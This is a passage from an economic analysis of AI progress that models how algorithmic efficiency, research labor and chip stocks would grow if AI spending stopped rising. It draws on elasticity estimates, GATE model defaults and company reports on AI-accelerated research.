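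If the ratio of wages to compute prices doubles, σ is 2 if companies respond by using four times as much compute per researcher, and 0.5 if they use only 1.4 times as much. The 27 yearly observations gave an elasticity σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so compute and researchers appeared to be good substitutes.

But larger models may need larger experiments. In an alternative version, Whitfill and Wu replaced the amount of research compute with the number of experiments it could run at the scale of the company's training runs. Compute became cheaper, but training runs grew so much that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. This version gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve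 nothing without extra experiments.

The two results have opposite implications. With an elasticity above one, a return to research above one is enough for self-sustaining acceleration on fixed chips. With an elasticity below one, ideas would have to get easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. (Their model doesn't let better algorithms increase the number of experiments, so the earlier objection applies here too.)

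Neither estimate is strong enough to decide the matter. Whitfill and Wu could not observe research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments at the same level for every company and year, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. When they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate of the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, even though the elasticity fell from above one to below one.

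History gives a weak reason to doubt that the elasticity is very low for compute in general. The ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude, and a shortage of either input has not obviously halted progress. The argument is much weaker for frontier experiments, whose number may have changed far less.

### A model with fixed chips

Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of inference chips. In the model, this requires both capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) and efficiency to grow fast enough.

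The return to efficiency research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows 0.92 log points a year, or 2.5×. This is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight is on the fall in inference costs at a fixed benchmark score, after removing hardware gains (1.17 log points). The other half is split equally among the pretraining estimate from Ho and colleagues (0.99), an estimate for computer vision (0.92), and the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gains that doesn't depend on scale (0.09). Research input, measured by staff, grows 0.86 log points a year.

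The return is therefore 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to keep progress from slowing. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the data are consistent with either a clear slowdown or a strong acceleration. The corresponding return for taking over human tasks is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

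Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of inputs from the ranges in the published evidence. Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, AI took over tasks fast enough, but efficiency grew too slowly to sustain the acceleration. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of such an acceleration, because the input ranges reflect only the available evidence, which is rather weak.

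The choice of data can easily move the central estimate away from one. The next table shows the return recalculated with other figures from the same paper.

| Basis | Efficiency growth | Research input growth | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's main estimate | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Inference costs only | 1.17 | 0.86 | 1.36 |
| Only pretraining gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
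| Experiment compute included as an input | 0.92 | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Research and engineering staff across the whole sector | 0.92 | 0.21 | 4.4 |

The last row shows a problem with measuring research at a few leading companies, which is that they also use ideas from universities and competitors. If research across the whole field grew more slowly than their own staff, each doubling of research produced more progress than the main estimate suggests. But many outside ideas may be useless at frontier scale, so the field's total staff is probably too broad a measure.

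The main estimate seems somewhat too optimistic for a stall in compute. All the efficiency measurements come from years when compute was growing, and only the lowest reflects an attempt to remove the benefit of larger runs. Tadepalli also leaves experiment compute out of the model, and acknowledges that it could be one of the biggest bottlenecks. Including it lowers the return to 0.80. If experiment compute then stopped growing and Ho and Whitfill's exponents were right, AI researchers would increase only the labor part of research input, and the return would be about 0.27. The 49% is best read as assuming that a shortage of experiments doesn't hold researchers back.

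Even with enough chips, a million AI researchers might be unable to divide the work into a million useful parts or combine their findings. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 piece for Epoch AI that such limits could delay an acceleration even after AI had automated research. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others, however many researchers are available.

### What AI companies report about their own research

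In 2026, companies began to publish evidence on whether AI already speeds up their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. But code is only one input to research, and more of it doesn't necessarily mean better models. Anthropic expects the trend to lead towards AI that can develop its own successor "given enough compute", so its forecast doesn't settle the dispute over whether algorithmic efficiency would keep improving without more compute.

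OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents in the company's research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the human staff worked. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices. The number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly, so the record doesn't show what agents would achieve with the same amount of compute. The company calls compute "another gating factor for progress" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

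An incident that August suggests that OpenAI's researchers could readily use more chips. New security rules restricted where they could run the company's Astra model, and the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell 59% in the following week. But researchers moved other models onto the freed chips so quickly that they offset about 85% of the drop. They evidently had other experiments waiting, though how much those experiments added to progress is unknown.

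Agents are also much better at some research tasks than others. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes figures that OpenAI published in November. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code. That low rate matters for AI labor supply because better serving code directly increases the work that existing chips can do.

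The strongest outside evidence concerns Anthropic. METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3× to 3×, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Lorica adds that the estimate falls to 1.4× when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR thought factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

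Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because parts of it are redacted. The report says Anthropic made the redactions to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even so, the finding may have consequences for Anthropic's safety policy. The policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration is met when progress is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI rather than extra compute is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR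 but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

This evidence makes it fairly likely that AI now speeds up algorithmic progress. But Anthropic and OpenAI were also rapidly increasing their compute spending. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration, but that does not show that the acceleration would continue if compute for experiments stopped growing. Tadepalli's separate analysis of Anthropic attributes a large part of the acceleration to research compute, which suggests that the acceleration would at least weaken.

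### An experiment that could settle the question

We lack evidence on how algorithmic progress changes when a company varies the number of researchers and the amount of compute separately. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomized trials to measure the elasticity. AI agents could make such trials easier, because a company can start many copies of the same agent, avoiding differences in skill between teams.

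A company could randomly assign teams of 10, 100 or 1,000 agents to chip budgets of three different sizes. Every team would try to reduce the compute needed to train and run a model that reaches a fixed score on realistic tasks. If ten times as many agents on the same chips made only slightly more progress, compute would be a tight constraint. If they made several times as much progress, research labor could substitute for much of the compute. The company would have to count the chips that run the agents separately from the chips the agents use for experiments, since a stall in compute growth would limit both.

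The trial would also need to last long enough to show whether ideas get harder to find. Improvements in the first month could come from easy changes that nobody had bothered to make. If the budgets stayed fixed for a year, the company could see how quickly the gains shrank and whether more efficient agents offset the decline.

Finally, someone would have to test each team's best methods in training runs of several sizes, including one near the frontier. Otherwise the trial would favor methods that work well on small models. At the prices used earlier, one run of 10^26 operations costs about $100 million, so only a few companies could afford the full trial. They could start with smaller runs and check whether the ranking of methods changed as the runs grew.

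## What would keep growing if spending stopped rising

If spending stopped rising, AI labor would keep growing because companies would still buy chips and researchers would still look for better algorithms. Better algorithms would probably add the most for the first few years. Which source adds the most after fifteen years depends on how much AI researchers duplicate each other's work, which nobody has measured well.

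### What happens to the stock of chips

Spending could keep pace with GDP, stay flat or fall. Flat spending is the simplest case to work through. Suppose spending stops rising after a period in which new compute grew 2.5× a year and price-performance grew 1.4× a year, slightly below the recent trend of 1.49×. Spending would have grown about 1.8× a year over that period.

Because purchases grew 2.5× a year, the whole stock is only 1.67 times as large as the latest year's purchases (1 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5² and so on). With flat spending, the same money buys 1.4 times as much compute next year. If no chips retire, the stock rises from 1.67 to 3.07 times that latest year's purchases, which is growth of 1.84×. It then grows 1.64× in the second year and 1.55× in the third, and annual growth tends towards 1.4×. If price-performance also froze, the stock would grow 1.60×, 1.38× and 1.27× in those three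 years, and its growth rate would keep falling towards zero.

Chips eventually go out of service, so the next table assumes that 30% of the stock is retired each year, as in *GATE*. It also assumes that GDP grows 3% a year after inflation.

| Spending on chips | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3% a year with GDP | 1.74× | 1.56× | 1.50× | 1.44× |
| Stays flat | 1.71× | 1.53× | 1.46× | 1.40× |
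| Falls 32% once, then stays flat | 1.39× | 1.39× | 1.40× | 1.40× |
| Falls 30% every year | 1.41× | 1.19× | 1.10× | 0.98× |
| Stays flat, and chips stop improving | 1.42× | 1.21× | 1.12× | 1.00× |

If spending grew only as fast as GDP, the stock would grow at nearly the same rate as if spending stayed flat. Even if spending suddenly fell 32%, the stock would still grow 1.39× a year. Spending would have to fall about 70% in one year for the stock to shrink.

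Some of this growth is a delayed effect of earlier spending. If chip purchases stayed flat, the original cost of all the chips in use would still rise 1.3× in the first year and roughly double in the long run. But flat spending wouldn't be enough to double inference compute every year, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario.

The retirement rate could easily be wrong. *GATE*'s 30% comes from failures among the 18,688 GPUs in Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Owners also retire working chips when newer ones make them uneconomic, and they keep old ones when compute is scarce. SemiAnalysis found that during the shortage of early 2026, some customers were renewing H100 contracts through 2028. If spending stalled because demand was weak, rents might not cover the electricity for old chips, and owners would switch them off sooner.

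### Algorithms with a flat research effort

If research effort also stopped growing, algorithmic progress would slow because ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli estimated a return to research of 1.07, with research input growing 0.86 log points a year. At those rates, each year of flat effort would add 0.86 times as much research as had been done before the stall. After T years,

efficiency = (1 + 0.86T)^1.07

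if researchers never duplicate each other's work. The table compares this with chips that keep improving 1.4× a year.

| Years of stall | Algorithmic efficiency | Compute per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9× | 1.4× |
| 5 | 6.0× | 5.4× |
| 15 | 17× | 156× |

Algorithmic efficiency would grow 1.9× in the first year, down from 2.5× a year before the stall, then only 1.2× in the fifth year and 1.07× in the fifteenth. The total gain from chips would overtake the total gain from algorithms after about five and a half years. For the average chip in use, this would take between seven and eight years, because older chips hold the average down.

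Total AI labor would keep growing, but more slowly. In this illustration, it grew 6.3× a year before the stall. With flat spending, flat research and 30% retirement, it would grow 3.3× in the first year, 1.7× in the fifth and 1.5× in the fifteenth.

### Chip research also needs money

That comparison favors chips. It holds the effort to improve algorithms flat but assumes that chips keep improving at their old rate, whatever happens to chip research. *GATE* instead applies Jones's research equation to both, with R as research spending. If R stays constant and efficiency initially grows at rate g, then after T years

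efficiency = (1 + β · g · T)^(1/β)

With a flat budget, λ, the exponent for duplicated work, has no effect, and progress depends only on the starting rate and on β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. By default, *GATE* sets the starting rate at 27.5% a year for chips and 70% for software, and β at 0.077 for chips and 0.32 for software. It also has an option that slows progress as efficiency approaches a ceiling, by default 100,000 times today's level for chips and 10,000 times for software.

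| Flat research, *GATE*'s defaults | 1 year | 5 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1.9× | 10× | 100× |
| Chips | 1.3× | 3.7× | 36× |
| Software, with a ceiling | 1.8× | 8.3× | 48× |
| Chips, with a ceiling | 1.3× | 3.4× | 22× |

Software now leads chips throughout, even though the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster in software. The ceiling on software efficiency is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 50 times to 100 million times today's level. If it is 50 times, software would gain about 20× in fifteen years, slightly less than chips.

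These results come from *GATE*'s research equations alone, with budgets fixed by hand. The full model calculates investment itself. In its summary of *GATE*, Epoch AI says the default settings immediately devote 20% of world output to AI development, and calls this unrealistic.

### Why duplicated work matters so much

The 17× and 100× estimates for algorithms differ mainly because they use different assumptions about duplicated work. We can estimate the return to research, λ/β, from past growth, but not λ and β separately. *GATE*'s return for software is 1.25, close to Tadepalli's 1.07. But the 17× estimate uses a λ of one, meaning no work is duplicated, while *GATE* uses 0.4 for research labor, based on the development of the chess program Stockfish.

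With λ at 0.4, 2.4 times as many researchers do only 1.4 times as much useful research. Useful research therefore grew much less than staff did during the rapid progress of recent years. This means ideas must be easier to find than they seemed, so a fixed staff can keep making progress for longer.

The next table uses the same assumption for both technologies. Algorithms start out improving 2.5× a year, with a return of 1.07, and chips start at 1.4× a year, with a return of 5.2. *GATE* takes the 5.2 from Davidson, and it is based on GPUs from 2006 to 2022.

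| Flat research, recent growth rates | 1 year | 5 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, no duplication (λ = 1) | 1.9× | 6.0× | 17× |
| Chips, no duplication | 1.4× | 4.3× | 34× |
| Algorithms, heavy duplication (λ = 0.4) | 2.2× | 15× | 130× |
| Chips, heavy duplication | 1.4× | 4.9× | 71× |

Algorithms contribute more than chips after one and five years under either assumption. After fifteen years, chips contribute more if there is no duplication, and algorithms contribute more if there is a lot. A chess program is weak evidence for the value of λ in language model development, but λ = 1 (no duplication) is unlikely because competing companies keep many methods secret and must work on some of the same problems.

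Chip progress would slow less than one might expect if research stopped growing, because past progress didn't depend on rapidly growing budgets. According to Evertiq's *Industry R&D spending to rise 4% after 2020 record*, chip companies' research spending rose 5% in 2020, to $68.4 billion. Staff at the leading AI companies has been growing 2.4× a year, so holding research flat would be a much bigger change for them than for the chip industry.

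Halving the research budget would also reduce the rate of progress by only 9% in *GATE*. The model assumes that research labor rises less than proportionally with money, which lowers λ from 0.4 to 0.14 when R is measured in dollars. The 9% figure is probably too optimistic for software, because *GATE*'s software budget of $5 billion a year is an estimate of researchers' pay (50,000 people at $100,000 each) and leaves out the chips they need for experiments.

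### What happened to chips after 2000

The technology slump that began in 2000 is a partial test of whether chips keep improving when sales fall. World semiconductor revenue dropped 32% in 2001, according to Vision Systems Design's *Preliminary statistics show semiconductor market to increase slightly in 2002*. At a symposium recorded in the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), the head of the American industry association showed revenue down about 37% as of July 2001.

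Chip companies cut research much less than their sales fell. Evertiq reports that their research spending has fallen in only four years since the end of the 1970s: by 10% in 2001, 1% in 2002, 10% in 2009 and 1% in 2019, when revenue fell 12%. The National Science Foundation's *Largest Single-Year Decline in U.S. Industrial R&D Expenditures Reported for 2002* shows that research spending across all American industry also fell in 2002, by 3.9%, the largest drop since the agency's survey began in 1953.

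Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell 63% a year from 1994 to 2001 but about 40% a year from 2001 to 2004, so growth in the performance a dollar bought slowed from 2.7× a year to 1.7×. Progress in the underlying technology doesn't seem to have slowed. Manufacturers continued to shrink the features on their chips at the same pace, and Intel's production cost per transistor on its leading processors fell about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005, with no change in trend in 2001. Intel's profit margins fell during the slump and then recovered, and the recovery kept some of the savings from buyers.

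Silicon Semiconductor reported a warning from the trade association SEMI that by 2010 the makers of chip equipment and materials could afford $10.4 billion of research a year but would need $16.2 billion to keep up with Moore's Law. Whether progress then slowed depends on how one measures it. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2015) found in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell 43% a year from 2008 to 2013, while the official index fell 8% a year. Other economists, including Coyle and Hampton, have found a marked slowdown.

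This history makes it unlikely that a year or two of weak sales would stop chip progress. It is weaker evidence about a fifteen-year stall. Companies protect research during a slump partly because they expect sales to recover, and they would have less reason to do so if they thought AI spending had peaked for good. But chip companies have historically spent an average of 14.6% of sales on research, and flat sales could support a flat research budget indefinitely.

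### A glut of chips

A stall in spending could also make chips cheaper at first. Chip makers build factories years ahead, so if spending went flat without warning, they would have more capacity than they needed. Memory makers have had this problem several times. Japanese producers oversupplied the market in 1985 and 1986, and prices fell so far that Intel stopped making memory chips. Prices fell rapidly again from late 1995 to mid-1998, after another large expansion of capacity.

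A mild version of this has already happened in the rental market for AI chips. Before late 2025, cloud companies had spare chips and competed to keep them busy, which is why rents were more competitive then, according to SemiAnalysis. A shortage then reversed the trend within months.

*GATE*'s formula for the cost of rapid expansion suggests that the effect could be large. At the default settings, a unit of new compute costs about 14 times the base price when the stock grows 2.5× a year, but 5 times when it grows 1.4×. The same money would buy 2.8 times as much compute after growth slowed. That estimate is probably too high, although a seller with a 75% gross margin could afford such a price cut.

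If spending and prices both fell by a third, companies could still buy the same amount of new compute. But thinner margins would leave chip makers with less money for research. Price drops caused by a glut also end. From mid-1998 to late 2000, for example, memory prices barely fell because the industry had consolidated and demand was strong.

### If AI does the research

Assuming that research effort stays flat may be too pessimistic, since flat spending still buys more compute every year. Researchers could use the extra compute to run more experiments and more copies of AI systems that do research.

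One can estimate the effect with Ho and Whitfill's formula, which gives compute twice the weight of labor. The table uses a return of 0.80, which comes from including experiment compute, assumes no duplicated work, and starts with efficiency growing 2.5× a year. In the AI rows, AI systems take over all research on the first day and initially supply as much labor as the human staff did. Their labor then grows with algorithmic efficiency and the number and quality of chips.

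| Researchers | Compute for research | 1 year | 5 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human staff | Flat | 1.8× | 4.6× | 10× |
| Fixed human staff | Grows 1.4× a year | 1.9× | 7.1× | 54× |
| AI | Flat | 1.9× | 6.0× | 17× |
| AI | Grows 1.4× a year | 2.1× | 15× | 650× |

AI researchers make only a modest difference on a fixed stock of chips, because they soon run short of compute for experiments, but a much larger one when chips keep improving. In the last row, algorithms would gain 650× over fifteen years and chips 156×, but most of the algorithmic gain would depend on the chips, since it would be only 17× with flat compute.

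If experiments weren't a constraint, Tadepalli's return of 1.07 would be just enough for progress to accelerate on fixed chips. Efficiency would rise about 240× in five years and reach *GATE*'s default ceiling of 10,000× within eight years. With a return slightly below one, progress would slow down.

Some better algorithms may also be useless without larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability equals T · A, where T is training compute and A is the quality of algorithms, but only while A is smaller than T. Beyond that point, better algorithms add nothing and capability stays at T². After a sudden leap in algorithms, AI researchers would have to wait for more compute to benefit fully. With a flat training budget and chips improving 1.4× a year, T² would still rise 1.96× a year, so the limit would slow progress but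 not stop it. The paper also suggests that researchers with fixed compute might turn to methods that work well in small training runs, as university labs already do to some extent.

The most pessimistic estimate for a stall comes from the data of Gundlach and colleagues, in which pretraining gains that don't depend on scale were only 0.09 log points a year. If only those gains continued, fifteen years of flat research would improve algorithms by about 1.3×. That is almost certainly too low for inference, because it leaves out distillation and better serving software.

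*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* studies hypothetical caps on compute and reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that only very tight caps would dramatically slow algorithmic progress. If spending stopped rising, the compute available for experiments would still grow, so the limit would be much looser than a cap.

### Forecasts of slower progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is the most direct forecast of a slowdown, though it covers what AI can do, not how much work it supplies. It studies METR's time horizon for software tasks, which doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew exponentially.

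In this model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute. When compute grows more slowly, training compute also grows more slowly, and algorithmic progress slows after a short delay. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If research staff keep growing at the same rate as before, the time horizon's growth rate falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

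Whitfill and colleagues apply this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, models that complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. The milestones may arrive earlier than projected, because growth in the time horizon has sped up since 2023.

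The forecast also depends on how time horizons respond to training compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share nearly the same algorithms. A proportional relationship between the logarithms of compute and time horizon fitted well over about four orders of magnitude, but the gains seemed to level off slightly at the top of that range. Allowing for this increased the forecast delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

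Tadepalli cites Whitfill and colleagues for the estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and compute for the rest. In their model, algorithmic progress depends on growing compute for experiments, so it would also fade if compute stopped growing. Time horizons, which now double every seven months, would eventually take longer to double than the 15 months they would need if algorithms kept improving at the current rate. Flat spending would slow growth less than flat compute, because compute would still grow as chips got cheaper. OpenAI's compute and time horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, so if its compute grew only 1.4× a year, its time horizon would grow at about the same rate and double roughly every 25 months.

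Research labor, human or AI, has no role in the model's main forecast, so the model rules out a self-sustaining acceleration by assumption. Its results are a reasonable guide to a stall if experiments are the bottleneck, but too pessimistic if AI researchers can get much more out of each experiment.

### Which source would lead

The last table compares the total gains in algorithmic efficiency and compute per dollar after spending stops rising. Each cell names the source with the larger gain, then gives its gain followed by the other's. Unless a row specifies otherwise, algorithmic research stays flat with no duplicated work, and chips improve 1.4× a year. Spending wouldn't lead in any row even if it grew 3% a year with GDP, because that would add only 1.6× in fifteen years.

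| Assumption | One year | Five years | Fifteen years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic research flat, chips on trend | Algorithms (1.9×, 1.4×) | Algorithms (6.0×, 5.4×) | Chips (156×, 17×) |
| Chip research also flat, no duplication | Algorithms (1.9×, 1.4×) | Algorithms (6.0×, 4.3×) | Chips (34×, 17×) |
| Chip research also flat, heavy duplication in both | Algorithms (2.2×, 1.4×) | Algorithms (15×, 4.9×) | Algorithms (130×, 71×) |
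| AI does the research, and its compute grows 1.4× a year | Algorithms (2.1×, 1.4×) | Algorithms (15×, 5.4×) | Algorithms (650×, 156×) |
| Only algorithmic gains that don't depend on scale continue | Chips (1.4×, 1.1×) | Chips (5.4×, 1.2×) | Chips (156×, 1.3×) |
| A glut halves chip prices in the first year | Chips (2.8×, 1.9×) | Chips (11×, 6.0×) | Chips (311×, 17×) |
| Chips stop improving | Algorithms (1.9×, 1.0×) | Algorithms (6.0×, 1.0×) | Algorithms (17×, 1.0×) |
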